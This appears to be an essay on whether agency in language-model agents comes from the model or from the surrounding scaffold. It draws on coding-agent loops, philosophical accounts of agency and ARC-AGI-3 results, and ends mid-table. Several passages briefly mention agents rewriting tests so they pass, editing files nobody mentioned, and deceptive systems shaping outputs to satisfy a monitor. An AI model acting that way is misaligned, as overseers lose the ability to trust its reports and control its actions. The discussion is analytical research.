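# Whether Scaffold-Dependent Agency Belongs to the Model or to the Surrounding System

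## Language models, scaffolds and the two answers to where agency lies

Scaffold-dependent agency is goal-directed behaviour over many steps that an AI system shows only when a language model runs inside other software. Alone, the model answers a question and stops. When a program lets the same model issue commands, shows it the results and calls it again, the two together can find a bug in an unfamiliar codebase, fix it and check the fix. People disagree about which part the agency belongs to. One answer credits the engineers who built the surrounding system. The other holds that the model already had the capacity and the software let the model use it.

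### What a bare model does

A language model is a neural network with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) that maps an input text to a probability distribution over outputs. A program splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), draws a next token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A bare model is one called once in this way, with no tools, no loop around the call and no stored memory. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, similarly describes the model on its own as taking in text and producing text, with nothing carried over to the next call.

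A bare model therefore cannot keep a goal past the end of a call. The goal is only text in the input, and the call does not change the weights, so a second call starts from the same state as the first. A bare model also cannot act. It can output a command to delete a file, but another program has to read the output and run the command before the file is deleted.

This is easy to overstate, because within a single call a model can write thousands of words, lay out a plan and work through it line by line, with each line depending on the ones before. But it cannot find out whether the first step worked before it writes the second. Even a single call needs a little software to draw each token and feed it back to the model, so "bare" is a matter of degree.

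### One coding task, step by step

A scaffold is the software around a model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and decides when to stop. Many engineers call it a harness. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines an agent harness as the "software scaffold around an agent", and Anthropic describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Hugging Face's glossary distinguishes the two terms where training makes the difference matter. In that context, scaffolding means the instructions, tool descriptions and output format that the model works from, and the harness is the part that calls the model and runs the loop.

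*Building a minimal AI agent from scratch* (Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues) introduces an agent of about 60 lines of code through a one-line request to fix the ValueError in main.py. Python raises a ValueError when a function receives an unsuitable value. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same agent cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line.

The scaffold first builds the input. In the minimal agent, the input is a message that explains how to mark a command and how to finish, followed by the user's request. Codex adds definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command can reach), any instructions the user has stored, and the name of the current folder. Either the scaffold's programmers or the user made each of these choices before the model contributed anything.

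The model then runs, and might output a sentence about needing to see the error, followed by a command that runs main.py. The scaffold's code doesn't contain that command, and its programmers didn't know this main.py existed. The choice of command comes from the model, given the input.

The scaffold now searches the output for the marked command and passes it to the operating system with a 30-second time limit. The scaffold also determines whether the command runs. The minimal agent runs every command, while other scaffolds ask the user first. The result, here an error message with a line number, depends on what is in the file and comes from neither the model nor the scaffold.

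Next the scaffold appends the command and its result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless, so each one contains the full history and begins with an exact copy of the previous input. This growing list provides the continuity of the task. The scaffold's programmers decided to keep it and fixed its format.

On the following calls, the model may output a command to print the file, then one to edit it, then one to run it again. The scaffold's code doesn't specify that order either. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar six-step sequence for the request "fix the failing tests", which starts and ends with running the tests, and explains that "Claude decides" in its text refers to the model's reasoning.

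In the minimal agent, the loop ends when the model outputs the word "exit". In Codex, it ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, which may be a report of success or a question. Responsibility for stopping is split between the model, whose output triggers the stop, and the programmer who wrote the rule that such an output ends the loop.

In a loop of this kind, the model supplies the content of each step, and the scaffold determines what counts as a step and what follows from it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the work the same way. It treats a model's tool call as a proposal, which the harness has to validate and sometimes reject, and otherwise dispatch and observe the result.

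### How thin or thick a scaffold can be

Guo and colleagues represent an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. They divide H into six parts: an interface for observations, a context manager, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance. The table describes roughly the same jobs in plainer words for a very thin scaffold and a commercial one.

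| Function | Minimal agent of Lieret and colleagues | Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Shell commands only, each in a fresh process | File search and editing, shell, web search, connections to outside services |
| Context (what the model sees) | Every message so far, in order | The history, or a summary of it once it grows too long |
| Memory between sessions | None | A file of project instructions, plus up to 200 lines of saved notes |
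| Scheduling | Calls the model again until it outputs "exit" | The same kind of loop, plus sub-agents that return summaries |
| Checking | Returns error messages to the model | Runs tests at the model's request; takes snapshots so that the user can undo edits |
| Permissions | Runs any command | Ranges from asking before each edit or shell command to a classifier that blocks risky actions |

The thin version does surprisingly well. Lieret and colleagues report that their recipe scores up to 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, only a few percent below highly optimised agents. The documentation of mini-SWE-agent, the research tool built on that recipe, recommends leaving even special jobs to the model. For example, it advises users who want the agent to submit a code change for review to tell the model to work out how, rather than program it in. This gives some support to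 the view that the model contributes most of the agent's ability, but the 74% is a score for the model and scaffold together and doesn't show how much each contributed.

Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives an example of a thick scaffold, in which a prompt wakes the system every hour to look for bug reports in a chat channel. The system is told to keep working until it has dealt with every report. For each fix, agents explore three solutions in parallel and a judge reviews them, all without pausing for permission. Such a system contains sub-agents, which are agents that another agent calls to do part of the job. Each has its own model and scaffold, and sometimes a supervising program, or orchestrator, coordinates them. "The model" may then not refer to any single model. Guo and colleagues note that when M contains several models, the harness must also determine which of them acts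 at each step.

A thick scaffold can also lose a goal. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code summarizes a long session, the summary may lose detailed early instructions, and it advises users to put lasting rules in a file that loads every time. If an instruction is lost this way, the system stops following it even though the model's weights have not changed.

### The tool view and the agent view

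The tool view holds that engineering choices create scaffold-dependent agency, and that this agency belongs to the system or its builders. The best-known related position is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". They accept that capabilities will probably rise indefinitely, but they distinguish AI methods, such as language models, from the applications that people have to build with them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of the limits on AI systems' power are, and should be, external to those systems. *AI as Normal Technology* hardly discusses scaffolds as such, so applying its argument to them requires counting a scaffold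 as application development.

The agent view holds that scaffolds reveal a latent capacity, one the model already has but shows only under suitable conditions, and that competition will reliably unlock it. This view best fits a worldview that treats AI as a potential superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold a rival worldview, take the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, as its main statement. The blogger oliviahelens gives a blunter version in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that a technology can have a gradual impact without being continuous with earlier ones. She considers AI the first technology that can act on the world with a mind of its own, and thinks a minimal push from a human might set off a long chain of unwanted actions. She grants that AI may lack agency in some sense, but thinks it is just as dangerous without it.

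The two pairs of positions do not match perfectly. Someone could believe that today's models have unused capacities for agency and still expect society to absorb them slowly, as it did electricity, or could fear superintelligence but expect it to come from elaborate systems rather than from anything already in the weights.

The word "elicitation" can also prejudge where agency lies. It means any effort, by prompts, tools, sampling or light training, to get the best or most telling behaviour out of a model, but it suggests drawing out something already there. Guo and colleagues use it in that sense for prompting, which they say brings out latent capabilities but cannot supply missing knowledge, keep track of a changing task or recover from failures over a long run. They turn to workflows and harnesses for those jobs. An evaluator who speaks of "eliciting" agency with a shell, a memory store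 and a retry loop has already leaned towards the agent view, perhaps without meaning to.

### Capability, tendency and what depends on the answer

"Agency" here can mean capability or tendency, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the other. Agentic capability is what a system can achieve by choosing and carrying out many steps towards a goal. Agentic tendency is what it is inclined to do when it has room to choose. In the main.py case, capability is whether the system can repair the bug. Tendency shows in whether the system responds to repeated failure by reporting it, rewriting the test so that it passes, or changing files that nobody mentioned.

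An agent's tendencies could come mostly from the model while its reach comes mostly from the scaffold, or the reverse. A model might show the same bad tendency in every scaffold, including scaffolds that supply nearly all of its reach. Or a very capable model might show no tendency to go beyond its instructions until someone prompts it never to stop. Hugging Face's glossary has a term close to tendency, "policy", which is borrowed from reinforcement learning and means the probability of each possible action in a given situation. According to Hugging Face, part of an agent's policy is in the weights, and the rest depends on prompts, tools, memory and the loop.

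The answer matters first for testing. If agency belongs to the whole system, testing the model alone reveals little, and evaluators need to examine each product as it ships and again whenever its scaffold changes. If the capacity lies in the model, they should test it before release with the strongest scaffold they can build, because somebody else will build one afterwards. This second approach works well for measuring what a model can do but badly for measuring what it tends to do, because when a prompt pushes a model towards some behaviour, evaluators can't tell what the model would have done without the push.

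The two camps also differ on how quickly change will come. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be slow, one application at a time, with organisations and regulators setting much of the pace. On the agent view, a better scaffold could let existing models achieve more within days, with no new training run to give warning. The camps therefore take different approaches to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain in which rising capability leads to rising power and then to loss of control. They would break it at the first link by keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous power. Their methods include monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the rule of least privilege, which gives a component only the access its job requires. A scaffold can implement much of this. Proponents of the superintelligence view expect attempts to break the first link to fail, so they concentrate on alignment,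 the effort to keep even a very powerful system from acting against human interests.

Where agency lies also affects whom to hold responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor give deployers and developers the primary responsibility for preventing accidents, as with other technologies. That keeps the blame on people but does not divide it between the firm that trained the model and the firm that built the scaffold. The agent view would shift more of the blame to the firm that trained the model, at least for behaviour that a foreseeable scaffold was bound to bring out. The division matters a good deal when a small company connects someone else's model to its customers' files and something goes wrong. It hardly matters to an injured third party when one company makes both parts, as OpenAI does with Codex and Anthropic does with Claude Code.

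## What counts as agency, and which definitions settle the question in advance

Engineers usually use the word "agent" for a model together with its scaffold, not for a bare model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows this usage and adds that the scaffold is necessary but not sufficient, because performance on goal-driven tasks also depends on the model's capability. Two engineers can therefore agree on which systems to call agents and still disagree about where the agency comes from.

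Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to offer deeper definitions, some of which settle the choice between the tool view and the agent view before anyone runs an experiment. Three objects help show which ones do: a file of weights on a disk with no program running, a single reply from a bare model, and a running loop such as the coding agent that repairs main.py.

### Behaviour that makes sense as aiming at a goal

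The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance (1987) sets a low bar for agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises it as the view that a thing is an agent if people can usefully understand its behaviour as trying to optimise an objective. The coding agent qualifies if "it is trying to fix the error" is a good guide to its next command, whatever is going on inside it.

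A test based only on behaviour can count too many things as agents. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe and reduce the flow of water. They object that one formal version of the intentional stance, by Orseau and colleagues, considers only what a system actually does and so might count the rock as an agent. Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

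They illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter lowers the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after cheese starts going left once it has learned of the change over repeated trials.

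Kenton and colleagues turn this into a formal test with a "mechanised" causal model. An ordinary causal model has variables for events, here the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanised version adds a mechanism variable for each event, which determines how that event depends on its causes. For the mouse's choice, the mechanism is the mouse's decision rule. If changing the mechanism that places the cheese also changes the decision rule, the model has an arrow between the two. Their algorithm uses such arrows to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

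Whether something counts as an agent can depend on how much of its history the analyst includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the learned policy once it is frozen.

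### Goals of the system's own

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from an idea they think most definitions share, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They derive three conditions from this that an agent must meet.

Individuality means that a system must produce its own boundary with its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because an observer groups them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would also be an agent and need another observer, and so on without end.

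Interactional asymmetry means that the system, rather than its environment, at least sometimes modulates the exchange between them. The paper rejects energy use as the test because a gliding bird uses very little. Statistical measures of influence also fail, since someone diving off a cliff moves in almost the same way as someone falling off it, even though only the diver set up the fall by jumping.

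Normativity means that the system acts according to a norm it generates itself, rather than one applied by a designer or observer, so it can fail by its own standard. Parkinson's tremors fail this condition because the person's body produces them but no norm guides them. A kitten warming up against its mother fails the asymmetry condition because the mother does the work, even though the warmth serves the kitten's needs. A bacterium swimming towards nutrients meets all three conditions, because it continually rebuilds itself, including its membrane, it powers its own movement, and that movement helps keep it alive. Barandiaran and colleagues say that things other than living organisms could also qualify.

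van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a threshold that requires neither life nor consciousness. They define agents as systems that things can be "up to", and hold that three factors always influence what is up to a given agent. Its accessible history is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways in which it can interact with its environment, and the agent can add to this set. The last factor is the external environment. The agent's actions and goals change these factors in turn. An agent can also form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with, as when a capuchin monkey that has learned to open food with a stone starts trying to crack other things.

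Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this model of agency to two systems from 2023. Coscientist, by Boiko and colleagues, uses GPT-4 to design and run chemistry experiments through four modules: a web searcher, a documentation reader, a code executor and a connection to laboratory equipment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider it more like a tool than an agent, because it can't add modules and its memory resets after each experiment. The generative agents of Park and colleagues control characters in a simulated town. Each agent stores its experiences, retrieves relevant ones before acting, and makes a daily plan that can change when, for example, another character invites it to a Valentine's party. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge that these agents do fit the model of agency, at least within the simulation, although Park and colleagues say that the behaviour doesn't imply genuine agency. The reasons for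 both verdicts mostly concern the software around the language model.

### Agency by degrees and agency by attribution

Another approach treats agency as a matter of degree. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose three dimensions as a starting point. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences and decision patterns are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without continuous human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how well it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first attempt fails. They want to separate these dimensions from intelligence, which they think existing agent benchmarks mix up with agency.

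MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who extend the causal account, list more dimensions of agency, including the range of options a system has, its influence on the world and the coherence of its goals over time. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another, as with the Go program AlphaGo, which they rate above humans for coherence but far below them for range of options.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reject a purely graded approach because people treat agents and machines differently in kind. We rely on machines but trust people, they argue, so it matters whether a system is really an agent or only has some agent-like qualities, in which case we should keep fail-safes in place.

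Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, make the more basic objection that nobody can locate or measure agency in an individual, because it is a status people attribute to one another and the attribution varies with the observer and the setting. They draw on linguistic anthropology, including work on Samoan, whose grammar sometimes gives overt clues about whom a speaker perceives as an agent. They also cite an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who talked with a chatbot found it agentic and others didn't. They argue that researchers should study when people come to treat a system as an agent they can hold to account, which they call the social licensing of agency. They also suspect a motive behind talk of "increasingly agentic" models, since a company that convinces the public its models are agents may be able to shift blame onto them.

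This account deals well with blame, but it can't replace the others. If a coding agent deletes a folder, the folder is gone whatever anyone calls the agent. An engineer who wants to prevent another deletion has to know what in the system led to the command.

### The six accounts against three objects

The table applies each account to the three objects. Some of the verdicts come from the works themselves, and the rest follow from their definitions.

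| Account | Weights at rest | One reply from a bare model | A running loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | No, there is no behaviour to interpret | Yes, in a thin sense | Yes |
| Causal definition | No, unless the training process is included | Depends on what counts as the policy | Depends on the same thing, with a better case for yes |
| Individuality, asymmetry, normativity | No | No | No, though it partly meets the asymmetry condition |
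| History, repertoire, environment | No | No | Depends on its memory, its tools and whether it forms new goals |
| Degrees | No score, since nothing is operating | Some score, mainly for preference rigidity | A score on all three dimensions |
| Attribution | Depends on who is judging, and where | Depends on who is judging, and where | Depends on who is judging, and where |

The cells for the causal definition are the hardest to fill in. A language model with fixed weights looks like the frozen policy that Kenton and colleagues exclude. However, they count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed, and they note that natural language is an easy way to inform people. Similarly, if a user tells a capable language model that two commands have swapped effects, the model will probably output the other command. MacDermott and colleagues rate language models highly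 for adaptation, partly because users can teach them some things in the prompt. A running loop can also discover the swap from the results of its own commands, without anyone mentioning it.

Whether this counts as adapting a policy depends on what "policy" means. It could mean the complete mapping from inputs to outputs, which the weights fix and no prompt alters. It could also mean the rule the model follows given everything in its input so far, which changes as the loop goes on. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the general problem that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. An analyst can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and their algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two versions. Their definition is precise, but it can't settle the case of language models until someone chooses how to describe them.

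The history account is hard to apply for a different reason, which is that new goals are hard to tell apart from subgoals. The minimal coding agent forgets everything when its task ends, much as Coscientist does, but its repertoire is less limited because it can use the shell to write and run new programs. Claude Code's saved notes give it some accessible history. A coding agent that decides to write a missing test has adopted a goal that nobody gave it, but the goal serves the user's request, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's examples don't make clear whether it counts as a new goal or only a subgoal.

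On five of the six accounts, weights at rest have no agency. Because weights never act by themselves, the file is not an agent, but it may still hold a capacity for agency. Whether it does depends on what it takes to have an ability without using it. So a supporter of the tool view can't conclude from this alone that the agency must come from the scaffold. A human genome in a freezer never acts and isn't called an agent either, yet nobody infers that it contributes nothing to what a person can do. If anything, the comparison understates the weights' contribution, since a genome needs years of growth and learning before it yields a skilled person, while the weights already contain the results of training and may need only a very thin scaffold.

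Three of the accounts largely settle the dispute by definition. The three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues rule out all three objects, so there is no agency for the model and the scaffold to share. The history account almost guarantees that the system is the agent, because fixed weights keep no record of what an individual copy has done. On the attribution account, there are facts about where people locate agency but no further fact about where it is.

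The intentional stance and the causal definition leave the dispute open. A researcher can apply either one to a whole loop, then put the same model in a different scaffold and see whether its apparent goals and ways of adapting carry over. Both also allow a possibility that neither side emphasises, which is that if the creation process counts, much of the goal-directedness may belong to the people and training methods behind the model and to the engineers behind the scaffold. The degrees account looks open too, but its method tends to favour attributing agency to the model.

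### Measuring a property of the system inside the model

Boddy and Joseph describe agency as a "system property", but they propose to measure and control it through the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They adapt a method from Chen and colleagues (2024), who used linear probes to read and then change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a pattern in the activations.

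With the proposed "agency sliders", an operator sets a target between −1 and 1 for each dimension. One probe reads the current score from the activations, and another supplies a direction v that corresponds to more of that dimension. At selected layers, the system replaces the activation vector h with h + αv, and a controller adjusts α until the score reaches the target. An α of 1 shifts the score by one standard deviation on a calibration set. An operator of critical infrastructure might choose low rigidity and low independence but high persistence. Boddy and Joseph say that the proposal still needs empirical validation.

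The combination is more consistent than it sounds. A model's activations depend on its whole input, which the scaffold assembles in a running loop, so activations measured during a task reflect both the model and the scaffold. It is also normal to control a whole system through one of its parts, as a driver controls a car with the throttle.

But the activations don't capture everything the three dimensions describe. Suppose two copies of a coding agent receive the same input and output the same shell command. One scaffold asks a person for permission before running the command, and the other runs it immediately. The activations and the probe's reading can be identical up to when the command is output, although the second system operates much more independently. The probe might well detect the other part of the definition, a model's inclination to ask for clarification.

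Goal persistence has the same problem. A scaffold that keeps calling the model until every test passes adds persistence of its own, and one that drops the user's instruction from a summary can end work on a goal the model would otherwise have kept pursuing. Preference rigidity fits the method best, since it mostly concerns which options the model favours across tasks.

The sliders would therefore measure the model's contribution to a system's agentic tendencies, whatever scaffold it ran in. That could be useful, but measuring agency as a system property would also require inspecting the scaffold's permissions, memory and stopping rules. Boddy and Joseph expect the sliders' units to mean the same thing across models and deployments. This would be true only if scaffolds had little effect on how a reading relates to the resulting behaviour, which is close to the point in dispute.

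Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, hold that behaviour recognisable as agentic arises only at the level of outputs and the surrounding scaffolding, and that nobody can reliably identify it in activations. They do not test this claim, and the opposing claim is also untested so far. Boddy and Joseph still have a good reason to examine a system's internal representations. A system that behaves deceptively could adjust its outputs to satisfy a monitor, and they expect its internal representations to be harder to manipulate.

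The gap matters for the regulation they suggest, which includes mandatory tests of high-risk agents before deployment, industry-specific limits on agency, insurance premiums based on measured agency, and a hard ceiling above which developers would have to stop. If these rules relied on probe readings alone, a company could pass the test, switch off its permission prompts and keep paying the same premium.

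### The argument that language models are not autonomous agents

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions from 2009 directly to systems like ChatGPT. They conclude that language models lack autonomous agency because of how the models work, not because they perform poorly. They also refuse to treat the question as one of social convention.

On individuality, they argue that a language model doesn't produce or maintain itself. People produce it, maintain it, and determine the environment in which it operates. It is also unclear what the "system" would be. Candidates include the input as it passes through the network, the network's fixed operations, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

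On normativity, they argue that nothing is at stake for the model. A bacterium that fails to find food falls apart, while a model that gives a wrong answer carries on unchanged. The model's standards come from a loss function, the measure of error that developers use in training, and the model plays no part in setting it. They add that a model can often identify its mistakes when asked, but never "realizes" them unprompted.

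Their verdict on asymmetry is softer, because a bare model only reacts to prompts but has some influence on what it does next by feeding its own output back in as input. They discuss five extensions that developers use to build agents: longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction with other agents. They say these increase the asymmetry and make a model less purely reactive. Their overall verdict stays the same, because none of the extensions gives the system an identity that it maintains or norms of its own. They call language models "interlocutor automata" rather than agents, meaning machines that can take one side of a conversation.

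Giving the loop more tools would not change this verdict, but having it maintain itself might. A loop would come closer to meeting the conditions if it had to earn the money for its own servers, repaired its own code and shut down for good when it failed, even though people would still make the chips.

Perrier and Bennett reach a similar conclusion about memory by a different argument. Because the model is stateless, any apparent persistence depends on how someone selects and summarises the history in its prompt. Several agents can also run on one model at the same time, which makes it hard to say which individual is acting. This is a problem for anyone who identifies the agent with the model, but less so for someone who identifies it with the whole loop, because the loop includes the stored history.

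The best reply to Barandiaran and Almendros is to accept their verdict but question how much it matters here. They concede that language models can comfortably count as agents on a computational theory of mind, which explains thinking as the processing of representations. Their stricter standard concerns whether a system's goals are its own and whether anything is at stake for it. The dispute over scaffolds is about systems that pursue goals effectively, whoever set them. A loop can delete a company's files while pursuing a user's goal, even if it has no needs of its own.

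Their point about mistakes also applies less well to a loop than to a chatbot. When the coding agent's command fails, the error message prompts a correction without anyone stepping in. They could correctly answer that the standard of success is still the user's, but the system uses that standard to choose its next action.

Some of their supporting evidence is also out of date. They thought it too early to say whether language models could even operate as if they were agents, because the models scored low on agentic tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes agentic capabilities as rising rapidly since late 2024, especially in software engineering. This doesn't weaken their main argument, which is still a strong one against inferring "this loop has interests" from "this loop pursues a goal".

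### The sense of agency used from here on

From here on, agency means choosing among actions over many steps according to their expected effect on a goal. The coding agent does this when an edit fails and it tries a different one because the program still doesn't run. As in the causal definition, the choices would change if the actions worked differently. The definition excludes the rock in the pipe and the thermostat, and it doesn't require an analyst to decide whether new information changes a system's policy or is just another input to it.

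The words "over many steps" exclude a single reply from a bare model, so only a running system can display agency under this definition. The definition leaves open how much of that agency comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, so it doesn't settle the question in favor of the tool view, though it could appear to. Experiments can investigate their contributions by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

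This definition is deliberately easy to meet. A chess engine that looks ahead meets it, and language-model agents differ from such programs in the range of goals they can pursue. The definition applies regardless of where a goal came from, so a system that only ever follows a user's instructions can have full agency. It omits the self-maintenance that Barandiaran and colleagues require, the new goals and individual history that matter to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, and consciousness. It also doesn't settle the question of accountability that concerns Timaite and Castelle, since a loop can meet the definition while the people who built and deployed it remain responsible for everything it does.

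## Latent capacity: the argument that scaffolds reveal what the model could already do

Only a running system displays agency in the sense used here, so the agent view has to be a claim about what the weights could do before anyone ran them. The argument for it has three steps:

1. The same weights act as an agent once someone puts them in a suitable scaffold.
2. The scaffold supplies no solution to the task.
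3. So the capacity was in the weights all along.

The first step is hard to dispute, given how well Lieret and colleagues' 60-line agent performs. The second is true of some scaffolds but not others, and it is often unclear what counts as part of a solution. A list of winning moves plainly counts, but a standing instruction to check the work before submitting it is harder to classify.

The third step doesn't follow from the other two. A scaffold that supplies no solution might still supply something else the system needs, such as memory, and then the capacity could belong to the model and scaffold together. Similarly, someone who can multiply two ten-digit numbers only with a pencil gets no answers from the pencil, but we can still reasonably ask whether she can multiply ten-digit numbers.

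### Having an ability without showing it

Philosophers use the word "disposition" for a property that a thing has but rarely shows. The simplest account defines dispositions by conditionals. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. On this account, the agent view follows almost immediately, because the weights would act as an agent if someone put them in a scaffold.

The philosopher C. B. Martin found a counterexample in the 1990s. Suppose a device attached to a dead wire makes the wire live at the moment anything touches it. Current would flow if someone touched the wire, so the conditional is true, but the wire is dead. Philosophers call such a device a fink. David Lewis repaired the account in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) by requiring that some intrinsic property of the thing, one it has regardless of its surroundings, stays in place and helps cause the response.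 The dead wire fails this requirement because it has to change before any current flows. Model weights meet the first half of the requirement because a scaffold doesn't change them, but it is an open question whether they contribute enough to causing the response.

Lewis's repair of the conditional analysis of dispositions does not handle masks, which block a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but the foam keeps it from breaking when dropped. If a scaffold can hide a model's ability in the same way, a low score with that scaffold is weak evidence that the weights lack the ability.

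The agent view also assumes that the capacity is intrinsic. Jennifer McKitrick argues in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions aren't. A key has the power to open a certain door, and it loses that power when someone changes the lock, even though the key hasn't changed. If agentic capacity is like this, two identical copies of a model could differ in what they can do because of the software around them. But the key's shape also gives it a lasting power to open any lock of the matching kind. People who worry about releasing a model's weights mostly worry about this second kind of power, since the model keeps it wherever the weights are copied.

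Writers on abilities similarly distinguish general from specific ability. A pianist on an island with no piano keeps her general ability to play but lacks the specific ability to play there and then. On the agent view, a bare model is like this pianist. The comparison works if a scaffold is like an ordinary piano, but less well if it is like a player piano, which plays the notes itself and only needs someone to work the pedals.

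Having an ability also differs from being able to acquire it. Most English speakers could learn Finnish, but that doesn't mean they can speak it. Similarly, a language-model agent that works out the rules of a new game over 200 moves may have been able to learn such games from the start, but it couldn't yet play that one.

Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin apply this literature to AI in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. "Reliably" excludes a single lucky success, and "if it tried" allows for models that fail because the prompt didn't get them to attempt the task. For a multi-step task, though, someone still has to specify the conditions under which the model tries, and those conditions consist largely of the scaffold.

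### The triviality problem

Without limits on the scaffold, the argument from steps 1 to 3 would imply that every model can do everything. For any output, someone can write a scaffold that calls the model, ignores its reply and prints that output. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar video games, describes a real example. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, released a scaffold that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves.

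Requiring the model to produce the output itself barely helps, because a prompt can contain the full answer and an instruction to copy it. In that case the weights cause the output, but this shows only that the model can copy. The agent view therefore needs a rule about which scaffolds count, and there are three obvious candidates.

One way to keep a scaffold from supplying knowledge of the task is to ban task-specific content. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that uses the same code and prompts for every game and contains no game-specific hints. With GPT-5.5, it fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. But knowledge of a task can also enter through the scaffold's design. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general scaffolds while they could see only three of the games, then tested the scaffolds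 on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% with no scaffold to 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. A scaffold can therefore suit some games far better than others without mentioning any of them. In *Kepler*, Wu (2026) describes an automatic check for game identifiers in the files an agent can read, but concedes that passing it doesn't rule out encoded game knowledge.

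Another candidate is to require that one scaffold serve many tasks. The scaffold is then unlikely to contain the answers, since its designer would have to build them in for every task, but a general scaffold can still add a general competence. A Python interpreter, for example, supplies exact arithmetic for any task. A model that needs Python to multiply large numbers correctly has shown that it can use Python, but not that it can do the multiplication unaided.

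The third is to require that the model select the steps. This is the best of the three, because agency here means choosing among actions by their expected effect. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), the program that controls the agent sees only the game's status, the level and attempt, and how many actions the agent has taken. It contains no game-solving logic, and the model chooses all the ordinary moves. The requirement is harder to apply to some scaffolds, such as Wu's, which includes a search program that can find a sequence of moves inside a simulation of the game. The model writes the simulation, but the search program may pick the moves.

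A scaffold that meets all three conditions can still contribute a good deal, but it can't contribute everything. A simple check supports the conditions. The replay scaffold scores 100% with any model, whereas all four of Rodionov's variants scored higher with a stronger model and with more reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

### ARC-AGI-3: an obstacle removed or a competence added

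In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score for a level is the human baseline's action count divided by the system's, squared, up to a cap. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)² = 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

Squaring makes differences look large. A system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%, and one that took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. So a wide gap between two scaffolds can come partly from wasted moves in games that the model solved under both.

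ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model on two scaffolds, using the semi-private games, which ARC Prize has not published. The standard scaffold lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations by replacing older material with something shorter.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard scaffold | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
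|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
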